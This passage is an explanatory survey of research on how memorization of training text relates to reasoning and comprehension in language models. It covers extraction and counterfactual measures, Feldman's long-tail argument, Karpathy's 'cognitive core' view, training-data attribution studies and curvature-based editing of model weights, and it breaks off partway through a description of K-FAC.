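# Does memorizing facts and text help or hurt reasoning and comprehension in language models?

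## What counts as memorization, comprehension and reasoning

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude learned to do this from enormous text collections, and some of that text stays in them. A model can recite the opening of a famous novel, name the capitals of most countries, and give the answer to a textbook exercise that appeared in its training data. Researchers call this storage memorization, and they disagree about how it affects a model's other abilities. Some think stored facts and examples help make a model accurate on new material. Others think models rely on them when they should work out the answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of language models, lists the trade-off between word-for-word memorization and reasoning among the field's fundamental problems.

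### How a model comes to store text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens and produces something like a very good autocomplete. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as conversations, which turns the autocomplete into an assistant.

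This training procedure doesn't separate learning how language works from learning what particular texts contain. A model needs a fact to continue "The capital of France is", but it can continue "17 + 25 =" using either a stored sum or a way of adding, and training rewards both equally.

A language model's weights can't store all of its training text. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, has about 0.07 bits of storage per token. Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, called what the weights retain a "hazy recollection" of the training documents and compared text in the prompt to working memory. He said a model asked about a book will often be roughly right, but will do much better with the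 relevant chapter in the prompt.

### Text, facts and solved problems

"Memorization" can mean at least three things. A model may store a passage and reproduce it word for word. It may store a fact and use it to answer a question whose wording never occurred in training. Or it may store the answer to a particular exercise and give it without working it out. One kind can occur without the others. *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset for studying how models take in new knowledge, tests separately for verbatim and factual memorization and reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contained it.

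A memorized item can also be general knowledge. Nobody can derive the capital of France from English grammar, so a model has to store the fact that it is Paris. The model can then use that fact to answer a question about the French seat of government, correct a mistaken quiz answer, or infer roughly where a member of the French parliament works, even if none of those sentences were in its training data. A stranger's phone number is stored in the same weights but is useful for almost nothing except reciting it. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) borrow psychology's distinction between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. They would like models to have the semantic kind without the episodic.

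Papers define memorization and comprehension differently, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about "memorization" while agreeing about what the models do. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) uses "memorization" only for near-exact retrieval of a token sequence, which typically fails if the wording changes more than slightly. It uses "comprehension" for learned associations that survive a paraphrase. By these definitions, a model that can recall a fact about Paris however the question is phrased comprehends the fact and has not memorized it, though many other researchers would call this factual memorization.

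Reading comprehension is the narrower, more practical ability to answer questions from a passage in the prompt. Reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate steps whose combination need not have appeared in the training data. Nwadike and colleagues describe it as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. They contrast two test questions. In the first, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the reader must choose where he might go. The link between "people" and the option "populated areas" is enough to answer it. In the second, a preschool program improved later success at school, and the reader must find the flaw in the conclusion that every child should have one. The correct option is that many of the other children had already had a different kind of schooling. To find it, the reader has to work out what the conclusion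 assumes and then check the options against that assumption.

### Measuring what a model has memorized

The most common measure of verbatim memorization is extraction from a prefix. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model, given the text that comes before it in the training data, reproduces it exactly by picking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In the paper's experiments, the continuation had to match for 50 tokens, about 25 words.

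A model might complete a text correctly only because the text is easy to guess. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-Neo, which had trained on the texts, and to GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on a different web collection. GPT-Neo completed 40% of them, while GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. The researchers deliberately weighted the sample toward duplicated text, so these percentages don't measure how much of the whole training set a model can recite. They estimated that share at 1% or more for a model with 6 billion parameters.

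Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that any claim of memorization needs this check, using similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training data ended. On ten-token continuations, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) addresses the same problem by dividing the probability of a continuation after its true opening by its probability without that opening. "United States of America" scores low because it is probable whatever comes before it.

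Extraction also misses some memorized text, so failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model has not stored it. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their sample from the 6-billion-parameter model when they prompted it with 50-token openings, and 65% with 450-token openings. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that results from short openings vary with the text placed before them in the prompt, while results from long openings are steadier. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also points out that the procedure searches only part of what a model could produce.

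Counterfactual memorization asks a different question: how much worse would the model do on this document if the document had been missing from its training data? Zhang and colleagues define the score of a document x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models that trained with x − average accuracy on x of models that trained without x

where accuracy is the share of next tokens the model gets right. Retraining a model once for every document would cost far too much. They trained 400 small models instead, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so that every document was in the training data of some 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. One set of models then gives scores for all the documents. An announcement in capital letters from the American Jewish Congress scored 0.65. A templated notice about stock options, one of many near-copies, scored 0.04.

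By this measure the Paris sentence scores close to zero, because thousands of other documents teach the same fact and removing one makes almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues designed the measure to filter out common knowledge, and "Paris is a city in France" is their own example. Repetition makes a passage easier to extract but tends to lower its counterfactual score (the correlation between the score and the number of near-copies was −0.39). A sentence can therefore be easy to extract and still have a counterfactual score near zero.

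Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 models to test whether memorizing a document helps with other texts. They measured each document's influence, the change in accuracy on a different text when the document is in the training data. For example, a report on a Butterball turkey recall slightly improved predictions of another outlet's story about the recall. Documents with very high memorization scores, above 0.4, had less influence on other texts than moderately memorized ones. The researchers suspect that many of these documents are low-quality text with nothing to reuse. The models were tiny by current standards, at about 112 million parameters, and went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models. The method is sound, but nobody can afford to use it on models of commercial size.

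Researchers use perturbation tests on problems a model already gets right. They change a problem slightly, for example by giving a farmer 14 eggs to sell instead of 12, and check whether the model still solves it. A steep fall in accuracy suggests that the model had memorized the original solutions, provided the new versions are no harder. But success doesn't prove that the model is reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school-math questions of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to work through the next question, while the second can answer it with something like muscle memory.

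Another approach, distributional memorization, compares a model's output probabilities with how often words and phrases occur together in its training text.

### Tests of recall, reading and reasoning

Whether a test can measure memorization depends largely on what is in the prompt. In a closed-book test, the model answers from stored knowledge alone. An open-book test includes a source text in the prompt, so a model could in principle answer without having stored the fact. Multi-step tests require several operations in a row, and a multi-hop question is a multi-step question about facts. For example, to name the river that runs through the capital of France, a model can combine the fact that Paris is the capital with the fact that the Seine runs through Paris, although it may instead have stored the answer to the whole question.

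Three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, come up again and again:

- TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and in closed-book form it mostly tests factual recall.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many academic subjects, and mixes recall with problem solving.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

MMLU is the hardest of the three benchmarks to interpret. One question asks what the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof is called. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and Nwadike and colleagues observe that even a careful human reader could not work out that label without having seen it before. All three benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that test questions or answers appear in the training data. A model can then answer questions from memory that were meant to test reasoning.

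### Karpathy's cognitive core

The best-known argument against stored knowledge comes from Karpathy's interview with Patel. Karpathy argued that pretraining does two unrelated things: it fills the network with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let a model pick up a pattern from its prompt or work through a problem. He values only the circuits. "You don't need or want the knowledge", he said, because models rely on it too much and do badly with anything unlike the internet.

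His main example came from his recent work on nanochat, a compact program for building a ChatGPT-like system. He had replaced a standard component for coordinating several graphics chips with his own routine, but coding assistants kept suggesting that he go back to the standard one. He thought they had too much memory of how people usually write such code, so they kept misreading code that did something else.

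Karpathy also compared language models with people. A model can recite a string of random characters after training on it once or twice, which no human can do. He thinks this human weakness is an advantage, because people who can't remember the details have to look for the pattern. He would therefore like to remove most of a model's memory and keep what he calls the cognitive core, a model with the strategies for solving problems but few of the facts. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough. Such a model would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

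Karpathy accepted that a model needs to know some facts. "Some basic curriculum needs to be there for knowledge," he said, because a model that had to look everything up could not think in its head. The main dispute is over how large that curriculum must be. The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes the appeal of a small model that runs all day on a phone, but says the main argument against it is that reasoning may itself need a lot of background knowledge. Karpathy argues from experience and analogy, not from an experiment, though several groups have since built systems that keep most facts outside the main network.

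### Feldman's long tail

The case for memorization began with a puzzle about image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "bird" or "plane". Neural networks often reproduce the labels of 95 to 100% of their training pictures, including wrong labels, which they can learn only by memorizing them individually. The networks that do this are among the most accurate on new pictures, even though textbooks treat it as a fault called overfitting. Vitaly Feldman offered an explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). He counts a label as memorized if the trained model gives it when the example is in the training data but probably would not if that one example were missing. Zhang and colleagues later adapted this definition to text. Feldman then asks what a learner would lose by not memorizing.

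To illustrate the argument, suppose a learner has 1,000 labeled photographs and ten possible labels. The world's photographs include 200 unusual kinds, such as a penguin from behind, that each make up one photograph in 1,000, and 5,000 very rare kinds that each make up one in 100,000. The rest are common and easy. On average, about 74 of the unusual kinds and about 50 of the very rare kinds will appear exactly once in training.

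In the test, each unusual kind makes up a thousandth of the new photographs, so the 74 kinds seen once account for 7.4% of them. If a single example is enough, a learner that stored the label of its one penguin from behind will label the next one correctly. A learner that didn't store it has to guess among ten labels and will usually be wrong. Over all 74 kinds, not storing the labels lowers accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points. The 50 freaks account for only 0.05% of the test, so storing them gains almost nothing. But the learner has about 124 photographs that are each the only one of their kind, and it cannot tell which kinds will come back, so it has to store the freaks as well to label the penguins correctly.

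Feldman proves a general version. In his basic model, where every label is correct,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of seen-once examples the learner gets wrong

Here τ is the average true frequency of a kind of case that has turned up exactly once. If τ is tiny, memorizing single examples is pointless. τ is large enough to matter when the data have a long tail, meaning that many kinds are each rare but together make up a sizable share of the data. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most frequent kind is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

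The argument holds only if the learner cannot predict the rare label from the other examples, and if one example improves its answers on others of the same kind. If a mislabeled picture belongs to a common kind, the other pictures already show the right label, and memorizing the wrong one can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, makes a similar point about data with many errors and says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

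In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on real pictures. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard image collections and compared the networks that had seen a given picture with those that had not. In ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing these pictures lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equal number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorized pictures therefore helped accuracy slightly more than randomly chosen ones, even though they included odd and mislabeled ones.

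They also paired each memorized training picture with the test pictures it helped the model classify. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs, covering 888 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 774 of those 888, only one training picture had this effect. When they retrained without the training pictures in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test pictures, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates, an accident of how people assembled the collection. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and these typically linked pictures that looked alike without being copies.

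All of this concerns image labels, which are quite different from the facts and passages a language model stores. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) applied the same test to language tasks, and the 2025 survey counts its results as support for Feldman. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further and argues that a learner can combine rare examples it has memorized to handle combinations it has never seen.

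### What each hypothesis predicts

If Karpathy is right, removing stored facts and passages from a model should leave its reasoning intact, and might improve it. A small model with a search tool should perform about as well as a much larger one on problems that don't require obscure knowledge. Models should do worst when a problem looks like something common in the training data but differs in an important way, as his synchronization routine did.

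Feldman's argument implies that any limit on memorization lowers accuracy, mostly on rare cases. Compressing a model, or training it under privacy rules that stop it from depending on any one example, should hurt most on the groups and topics with the fewest examples. The loss should be close to zero where the data vary little and examples are plentiful. Feldman and Zhang found much smaller effects of this kind in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

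The two predictions could both be true. A model could need memorized single examples to answer questions about rare things and still reason just as well without them. An experiment that deletes memorized material therefore has to score recall of rare facts separately from performance on new problems.

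## Tracing answers back to the training text, task by task

Before deleting anything from a model, researchers can check how closely its answers follow its training text. If a model recalls trivia but works out arithmetic, its trivia answers should follow that text more closely than its arithmetic answers do. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on trivia, exam questions, translation and math problems in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*. They mainly used Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, because its training text, the Pile (about 207 billion tokens), is public.

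The older measures of memorization didn't suit this purpose. Extraction detects long word-for-word copies, but the answer to a trivia question may be two words long. Measuring counterfactual memorization requires retraining the model many times. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed distributional memorization, which requires only one trained model and a searchable copy of its training text.

### From phrase pairs to a correlation

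The method starts with a question and its correct answer. For example, one TriviaQA question is which female artist had hits with "Feel Like Making Love" and "The First Time Ever I Saw Your Face", and the answer is Roberta Flack. The researchers pair short phrases from the question, such as "time ever saw", with the answer. They use a separate language model to score how close the two phrases in each pair are in meaning, and keep only the pairs that score high enough.

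They then search the Pile for each pair and calculate

corpus probability = times both phrases occur in the same document ÷ times the question phrase occurs

If "time ever saw" occurs 1,000 times, and 300 of those times "Roberta Flack" is in the same document, the corpus probability is 0.3. Next they give the model the question and record the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Distributional memorization compares the two over all the pairs in a test:

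distributional memorization = ρ(log corpus probability, log model probability)

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the numbers in two lists. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

As a toy example, take five pairs from five different questions, with invented probabilities:

| Question phrase | Answer | Corpus probability (rank) | Model probability (rank) | Difference in rank |
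|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride and Prejudice | Jane Austen | 0.80 (1) | 0.90 (2) | 1 |
| first moon landing | Neil Armstrong | 0.50 (2) | 0.95 (1) | 1 |
| time ever saw | Roberta Flack | 0.30 (3) | 0.60 (3) | 0 |
| The Night Watch | Rembrandt | 0.10 (4) | 0.03 (5) | 1 |
| large fleshy root | tapioca | 0.02 (5) | 0.05 (4) | 1 |

With n pairs and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1)). Here n = 5 and the squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This model mostly assigns higher probability to the answers that its training text links more often to the question.

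The model assigns "Roberta Flack" the same probability whichever phrase of the question the researchers pair it with, so the pairs have to come from different questions. The correlation therefore measures whether the model is more confident on questions whose answers are more probable given the corpus.

Wang and colleagues define distributional generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model counts as generalizing more when its probabilities follow the corpus less closely.

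### Results for the four tasks

TriviaQA had the highest correlation, above 0.35 with three-word phrases. It rose with model size, and larger models also answered more questions correctly.

The researchers divided MMLU's subjects into those that mainly need knowledge and those that mainly need reasoning. With three-word phrases, the correlation was above 0.25 for the knowledge group and clearly lower for the reasoning group. With five-word phrases, it was about the same for both. In both groups, the correlation fell as the models grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that MMLU tests rarer facts than TriviaQA does, so a larger model has to make those facts more probable than their frequency would imply. The division is debatable because professional medicine and high-school biology are in the reasoning group, though both need a lot of recall.

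For translation, the models' probabilities showed no statistically significant correlation with the counts of matching phrase pairs in the Pile at any model size, although the models did translate better into languages with more of these pairs. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the Pile, which Wang and colleagues attribute to translation skills carrying over between languages. These new pairs can be wrong. The 12-billion-parameter model translated "golden parachutes" into Spanish as "bonos de la parrilla", roughly "grill bonuses".

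GSM8K showed no significant correlation either. For this task, the researchers instead reported how often the corpus and the model put two phrase pairs in opposite orders, which happened more often with larger models.

They concluded that models rely on memorization for simple factual questions and on generalization for harder reasoning. Researchers have since also tested this ranking of tasks by editing models' weights. As a further check, they estimated how much training on particular documents contributed to correct answers. Documents containing both phrases of a pair contributed more than documents containing only the answer. At the largest model size, the contribution was highest for TriviaQA, then MMLU, then translation. The estimate used only 50 documents per test question because each document takes a lot of computation.

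### Rewriting the prompt

If recall benefits from familiar text and reasoning doesn't, changing the wording of the instructions should affect the two differently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite each task's instructions, once to make the wording as common as possible in the training text and once to make it as rare as possible. After each attempt, they told GPT-4o how often the prompt's three-word phrases occurred in that text. They also tested OLMo, an open model family trained on a larger public corpus, and versions of both families fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

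| Test and wording | OLMo 7B | OLMo-Instruct 7B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia-Instruct 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, common | 36.4 | 29 | 17 | 23.5 | 28.7 |
| TriviaQA, rare | 29.8 | 10 | 9 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| GSM8K, common | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, rare | 3.1 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

The TriviaQA result for OLMo 7B is too large to be chance, since 6.6 points on a test of about 10,000 questions is about 660 answers. The GSM8K result is much weaker. OLMo 7B solved about 33 of the 1,319 problems with the common wording and 41 with the rare wording, and the difference for Pythia 12B is about one problem. All five models did slightly better with the rare wording, but their results are not independent because they shared just two pairs of GSM8K prompts, one for each training corpus.

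The two prompts also differ in more than frequency. OLMo's rare GSM8K prompt asks for an explanation of "each calculation and logical step", while the common one asks for the solution "efficiently". Asking for a fuller explanation could help by itself. Common wording also raised OLMo-Instruct's TriviaQA score by 19 points but Pythia-Instruct's by almost nothing, which is odd if common wording generally helps recall.

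### Why following frequency is not the same as storing facts

A more basic flaw in the GSM8K result is that the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, so analyzing their probabilities can't show how a model solves such problems. A model that assigned probabilities at random would also show no correlation with the corpus, so it would be generalizing by Wang and colleagues' definition.

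A model that had stored every trivia answer perfectly could still show a low correlation. If it gave each answer a probability close to 1, its probabilities would hardly vary from question to question, while the corpus probabilities still would, so the correlation would be close to zero. This might partly explain why the correlation on the knowledge half of MMLU fell as model size increased. The larger models may have stored the rare facts better, rather than relying less on memory.

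A high correlation is ambiguous too. Questions about famous people may be easier for several reasons, including that a famous name is a good guess. More text about a subject also gives a model more chances to learn general things about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this second point when they discuss how accuracy rises with phrase counts. They introduced the correlation to separate the two explanations, but it doesn't fully separate them.

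Researchers can get better evidence of cause by changing the training text. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four different corpora and compared the word frequencies in each corpus with those in ten benchmarks. Their measure is

mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share of the training text. The mismatch is small when words that are common in the benchmark are also common in training. On every benchmark, corpora with a smaller mismatch produced more accurate models.

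Kim and colleagues then selected documents from one corpus to reduce the mismatch with seven science and commonsense tests, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text. Accuracy on those seven tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of reduction, but showed no such trend on four other tests. The choice of training text therefore caused the improvement. But documents that use the words of a science test are usually about science, so the models may have learned the subject as well as particular facts. None of these benchmarks requires a long calculation, so the experiment provides little evidence about GSM8K.

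### Which documents influence an answer

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that had made an answer more probable. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 math questions. The math questions involved finding the slope of a line through two points, solving simple equations, and doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. Each model got at least 80% right on the types of problem it was given, so the study avoids the main weakness of the Pythia result.

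Ruis and colleagues used an influence function to estimate, without retraining the model, how much each document had changed the answer's probability:

influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

L(x) is the model's prediction error on the document, and its gradient ∇L(x) is the direction of weight change that increases this error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, so the formula has a minus sign. H describes how sharply the total training error curves in each direction, and multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the weight change larger in directions where it curves less. ∇f is how the log-probability of the answer responds to a change in the weights. A positive result means the document made the answer more probable.

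H is far too large to calculate for a model with billions of weights, so the researchers approximated it. They checked the method on a smaller scale by removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of random documents.

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens, and looked for each question's answer in its 500 most influential documents. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the math questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. They attribute the larger model's lower factual figure to more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened.

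To check whether the math answers were missing from the sample, the researchers searched a random part of it. They found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, in documents that had not ranked among the 500 most influential. The model had therefore seen some of these sums, but they had little influence on its answers. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three such steps, so the low figures for those problems are less informative, because a document can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample.

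The influential documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, for example in a JavaScript function that finds the equation of a line. At least one such document was in the top 100 for each of the 20 slope questions with the larger model, and for 16 of them with the smaller one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Neither did most of the control questions, which looked like the math questions but required no reasoning, so similar wording can't explain most of the effect. Some of it seemed to come from the formatting of the reasoning steps.

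Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from worked examples, formulas and code. This fits Karpathy's distinction between knowledge and problem-solving, but it doesn't show that the two can be separated. To find a slope, a model has to know the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), which is itself a stored fact, though it helps with far more problems than 7 − 4 = 3 does.

The sample leaves out most of the training text, so the models might depend on rare documents outside it, including some that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the influential documents they found were relevant. They also studied only pretraining, treated the attention part of the network as fixed, and tested no reasoning outside mathematics. They acknowledge that a model may retrieve an answer when a test problem appears often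 enough in training.

Two later papers tested the value of procedures more directly. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract sequences generated by simple rules before giving them ordinary text. One type consisted of correctly matched brackets, which contain no facts about the world. Training on these brackets raised accuracy at finding an item hidden in a long prompt from 10% to 98%, though this task tests only a small part of reasoning.

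Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, turned records of models solving problems into 32 million short descriptions of how to handle particular subproblems. They gave a model relevant descriptions while it worked on a new problem. Averaged over their models and six math, science and coding benchmarks, results improved by 19.5% over no retrieval, and by 8.9% over making the same number of attempts without the descriptions. Retrieving ordinary documents helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. The models received these procedures in the prompt, so the result shows that procedures are useful but not that the models had stored them during pretraining.

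### How the correlation changes during training

Wang and colleagues mainly compared finished models of different sizes. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked distributional memorization during the training of Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They compared this memorization with changes in the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text.

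They measured how many directions these representations use with a quantity called effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i. If four directions each have a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has almost all of it, the effective rank is close to 1.

Effective rank fell quickly at the start of training, then rose two- to threefold, and then fell again. Distributional memorization on TriviaQA peaked late in that rise and then stayed level or declined slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came after that peak, so the models got much better at answering factual questions without their probabilities following the corpus more closely.

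This is further evidence that distributional memorization doesn't measure how many facts a model has stored. The version used here predicts each token from the longest preceding string that occurs in the training text. For TriviaQA, about 89% of those strings had five tokens or fewer, so this version mostly measures whether a model has learned common short phrases. Nobody has reported the same curve for the version based on related phrase pairs, which gave higher correlations in finished models.

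Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the later gains come from learning to use longer stretches of text. The models may instead have still been learning rare facts. In the researchers' simplified model of the three phases, common categories separate first and rare ones only in the last phase. The researchers describe their findings as primarily correlational, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

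*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six versions of OLMo saved at different points in its training. The more often a fact occurred in the training text, the more likely the model was to recall it. This relationship was already strong early on and held throughout training.

### Newer open models

OLMo 2, a later version of OLMo, can solve most GSM8K problems, and its training text is also public. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared its answers on material from its training data with those on material it had not seen. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 80 to 83% of multiple-choice questions about facts in its training text, but only 44% of those about events after its release. Guessing would give 25%. The gap is partly due to the researchers removing every question about later events that any of three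 OLMo 2 models could answer without the multiple-choice options. A gap remained when they kept all the questions, though its size varied.

The differences in math were much smaller. The same model solved 90% of the GSM8K problems from its training data on the first attempt, 88% of the official test problems, and 82 to 83% of two newer sets in the same style. It solved only 72% of another set of math problems that was also in its training data. Difficulty mattered more than whether the model had seen the problems. The gap between GSM8K training and test problems also shrank as models got larger, from 6 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model to 2.5 in the largest, while the gap on facts hardly changed.

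Ye and colleagues also tested names that occur exactly once in the training text. The largest model answered 68% of questions about them correctly, compared with 92% for very common names. A single mention may therefore be enough for a model to store something useful, as Feldman's argument requires. Some of the correct answers will have been guesses, though, since the model answered 44% of questions correctly about events it couldn't have known about.

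These results, from models that can do the math, support Wang and colleagues' broad contrast between facts and math, but a closer look at individual reasoning steps complicates it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, examined the written reasoning of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which solved 82% of GSM8K problems. At each token in a selected step, they took the 20 most probable candidates and checked whether the candidates' probabilities followed their frequencies in the training text. They ran separate checks for how often candidates appeared next to the preceding words, alongside important words in the question, and alongside important words in the answer so far.

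The highest of these three correlations was larger for math problems than for simpler counting and capitalization tasks. On ordinary problems, it was also higher in correct steps than in incorrect ones, so following familiar patterns seemed to help. On versions with unusual numbers, such as decimals or binary, it was higher in incorrect steps. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a word was "appearing 5 times", and the phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text.

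Accuracy on the math problems fell from 82% to 26% when the researchers introduced the unusual numbers. Binary arithmetic is harder anyway, so the drop doesn't measure memorization alone. The correlations suggest that a model can solve a new problem using patterns from its training text for many of the steps, which a single score for the whole answer would miss. They don't prove that the common phrases caused the errors.

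*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested cause and effect in a still newer model, Olmo 3 7B. In the data for the later part of its pretraining, 83% of the artificially generated examples of step-by-step reasoning begin with "Okay". The researchers edited this data and retrained the model so that it started reasoning in response to "Chicken" or the instruction "Think duck duck goose" instead. The model had learned to associate an arbitrary word with step-by-step reasoning, and this affected whether it used an ability it already had. The effect also depended on the word's position. Inserting "Okay" in the first or second paragraph of an answer gave 69 to 71% accuracy, compared with 38% without it, while inserting it in the third to sixth paragraph gave only 23 to 30%.

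## Removing memorized text from a trained model's weights

A correlation between a model's answers and its training text can't show how the model would perform without the memorized material, so researchers have to change the model to find out. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted parts of the weights of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and retested it. They work at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. The company's summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, quotes Karpathy's suggestion that models might improve with less memory. As he would predict, the edited model lost most of its ability to recite text and kept nearly all of its logic scores, but it also got much worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts.

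### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The loss is the model's prediction error. You can picture it as the height of a landscape in which every weight is a coordinate. A trained model sits near the bottom of a valley. Changing the weights in some directions raises the loss steeply, while changing them in others hardly matters. Curvature measures this difference. For a small step of size t from the bottom of the valley in direction u,

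increase in loss ≈ ½ × t² × curvature along u

When a model has memorized a phone number, a small change to the weights involved can ruin the prediction, because every digit has to be exactly right. The loss on that text is therefore sharply curved, and earlier researchers used this curvature to detect memorized examples.

Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, which reverses the pattern. In a sample of 100,000 texts, for example, a direction that matters only for the phone number might have a curvature of 1,000 on that text and zero on all the others, for an average of 0.01. Another direction, which helps the model match verbs to their subjects, might have a curvature of 2 on every text. The phone-number direction would then be 200 times flatter on average, even though it is 500 times sharper on its own text.

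Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove whatever only a few texts depend on, without requiring a list of the memorized passages. However, a direction can be flat for other reasons, such as supporting a skill that the model rarely needs.

### Finding and deleting the flat components

The edit changes weight matrices in the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Each matrix W turns one list of numbers into another. Calculating its curvature exactly is impractical because it requires a table with an entry for every pair of weights. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its table would have a trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces this table with two tables of a million entries each.

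They ran about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training mixture through the model. At each token, they recorded the activations a, which are the numbers going into W, and the gradient g, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of W's outputs. To calculate g, they drew the "correct" next token from the model's own predictions, as this way of estimating curvature requires. They then averaged over the sample:

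A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

curvature of W ≈ G ⊗ A

The table aaᵀ contains the product of every pair of numbers in a, so A records which inputs tend to be large together. G does the same for the gradients. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of G by every entry of A.

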